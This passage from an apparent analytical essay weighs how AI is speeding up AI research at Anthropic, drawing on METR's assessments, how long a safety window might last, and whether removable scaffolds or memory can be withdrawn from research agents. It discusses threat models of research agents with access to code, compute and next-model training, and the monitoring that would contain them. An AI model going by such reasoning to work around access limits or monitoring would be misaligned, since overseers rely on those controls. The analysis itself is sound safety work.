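where compute means the computing power for research. Doubling progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, but if compute grows in step, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing, and that AI's share of the acceleration is then under 50%. If so, limits on research computing could slow development even after models have acquired every skill that the work requires.

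METR's assessment shows that work at one leading company probably sped up a lot despite a human bottleneck. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models can do research alone, or that alignment research is speeding up as much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Alignment research often lacks clear answers, so AI may well speed up capabilities work more than safety work, which is the outcome Carlsmith fears.

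METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

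### How long the period might last

Faster progress shortens any useful period between a model gaining research ability and gaining dangerous ability. A period that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months at 1.9 times that pace, or almost nine at 1.4 times. These figures assume that the missing skill improves along with the benchmarks. The period might last longer if that skill depends on slow physical practice, or end in a day if a new scaffold can supply it.

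In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This gives some support to the idea that models can do a lot for AI research while the risk remains low, at least for a time. It is less clear whether they did as much for alignment research.

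The warning now applies to Anthropic's plans as well. The company's threshold is progress about twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause and the company either observes or expects the speedup. Cotra thought in early November that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, the company said in its amended securities filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. A developer planning to use the period for safety work therefore can't assume that it will have years to get started.

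### Repairs that people can withdraw

Developers have a good reply to much of this. Repairs also help safety research, and developers can control where they are used. A company could give a long-term memory to a research agent on an isolated computer, test the agent for dangerous skills, and remove the memory if the results were bad. Customers would never receive the memory. A separate repair gives the company more chances to stop than a new model with every skill built in.

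This works best when the repair is a scaffold, a tool or a removable adapter. If the developer trains the skill into the model's main parameters, removing it means going back to an older version, which few research teams would want to do. Even with a removable repair, the skill can become permanent if the next model no longer needs the repair, as happened with Sonnet 4.5 on one of the networks where its predecessors had needed Incalmo. The company also has to test the agent with the memory and all its other tools switched on.

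A repaired research agent may also work in an unusually dangerous place, with access to the company's code, its computing and the training of the next model, which ordinary customers don't have. For closed models, the argument for repairs is therefore convincing only if the company limits the agent's access, monitors what it does, and is willing to lose some research time when a test goes badly. Commercial pressure may make that last condition the hardest to meet.

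The same repair is much harder to justify with open-weight models. Independent alignment researchers benefit from examining a model's parameters and attaching better tools, but so does anyone planning harm, and nobody can withdraw a scaffold that people have already copied. Whether to publish a repair therefore depends heavily on which capability it improves. A program that checks whether an explanation of a neural network predicts its behaviour would mostly improve C, so publishing it should help research far more than it helps people planning harm. A general memory system that lets an agent work alone for a month would improve B for everyone who downloads it.
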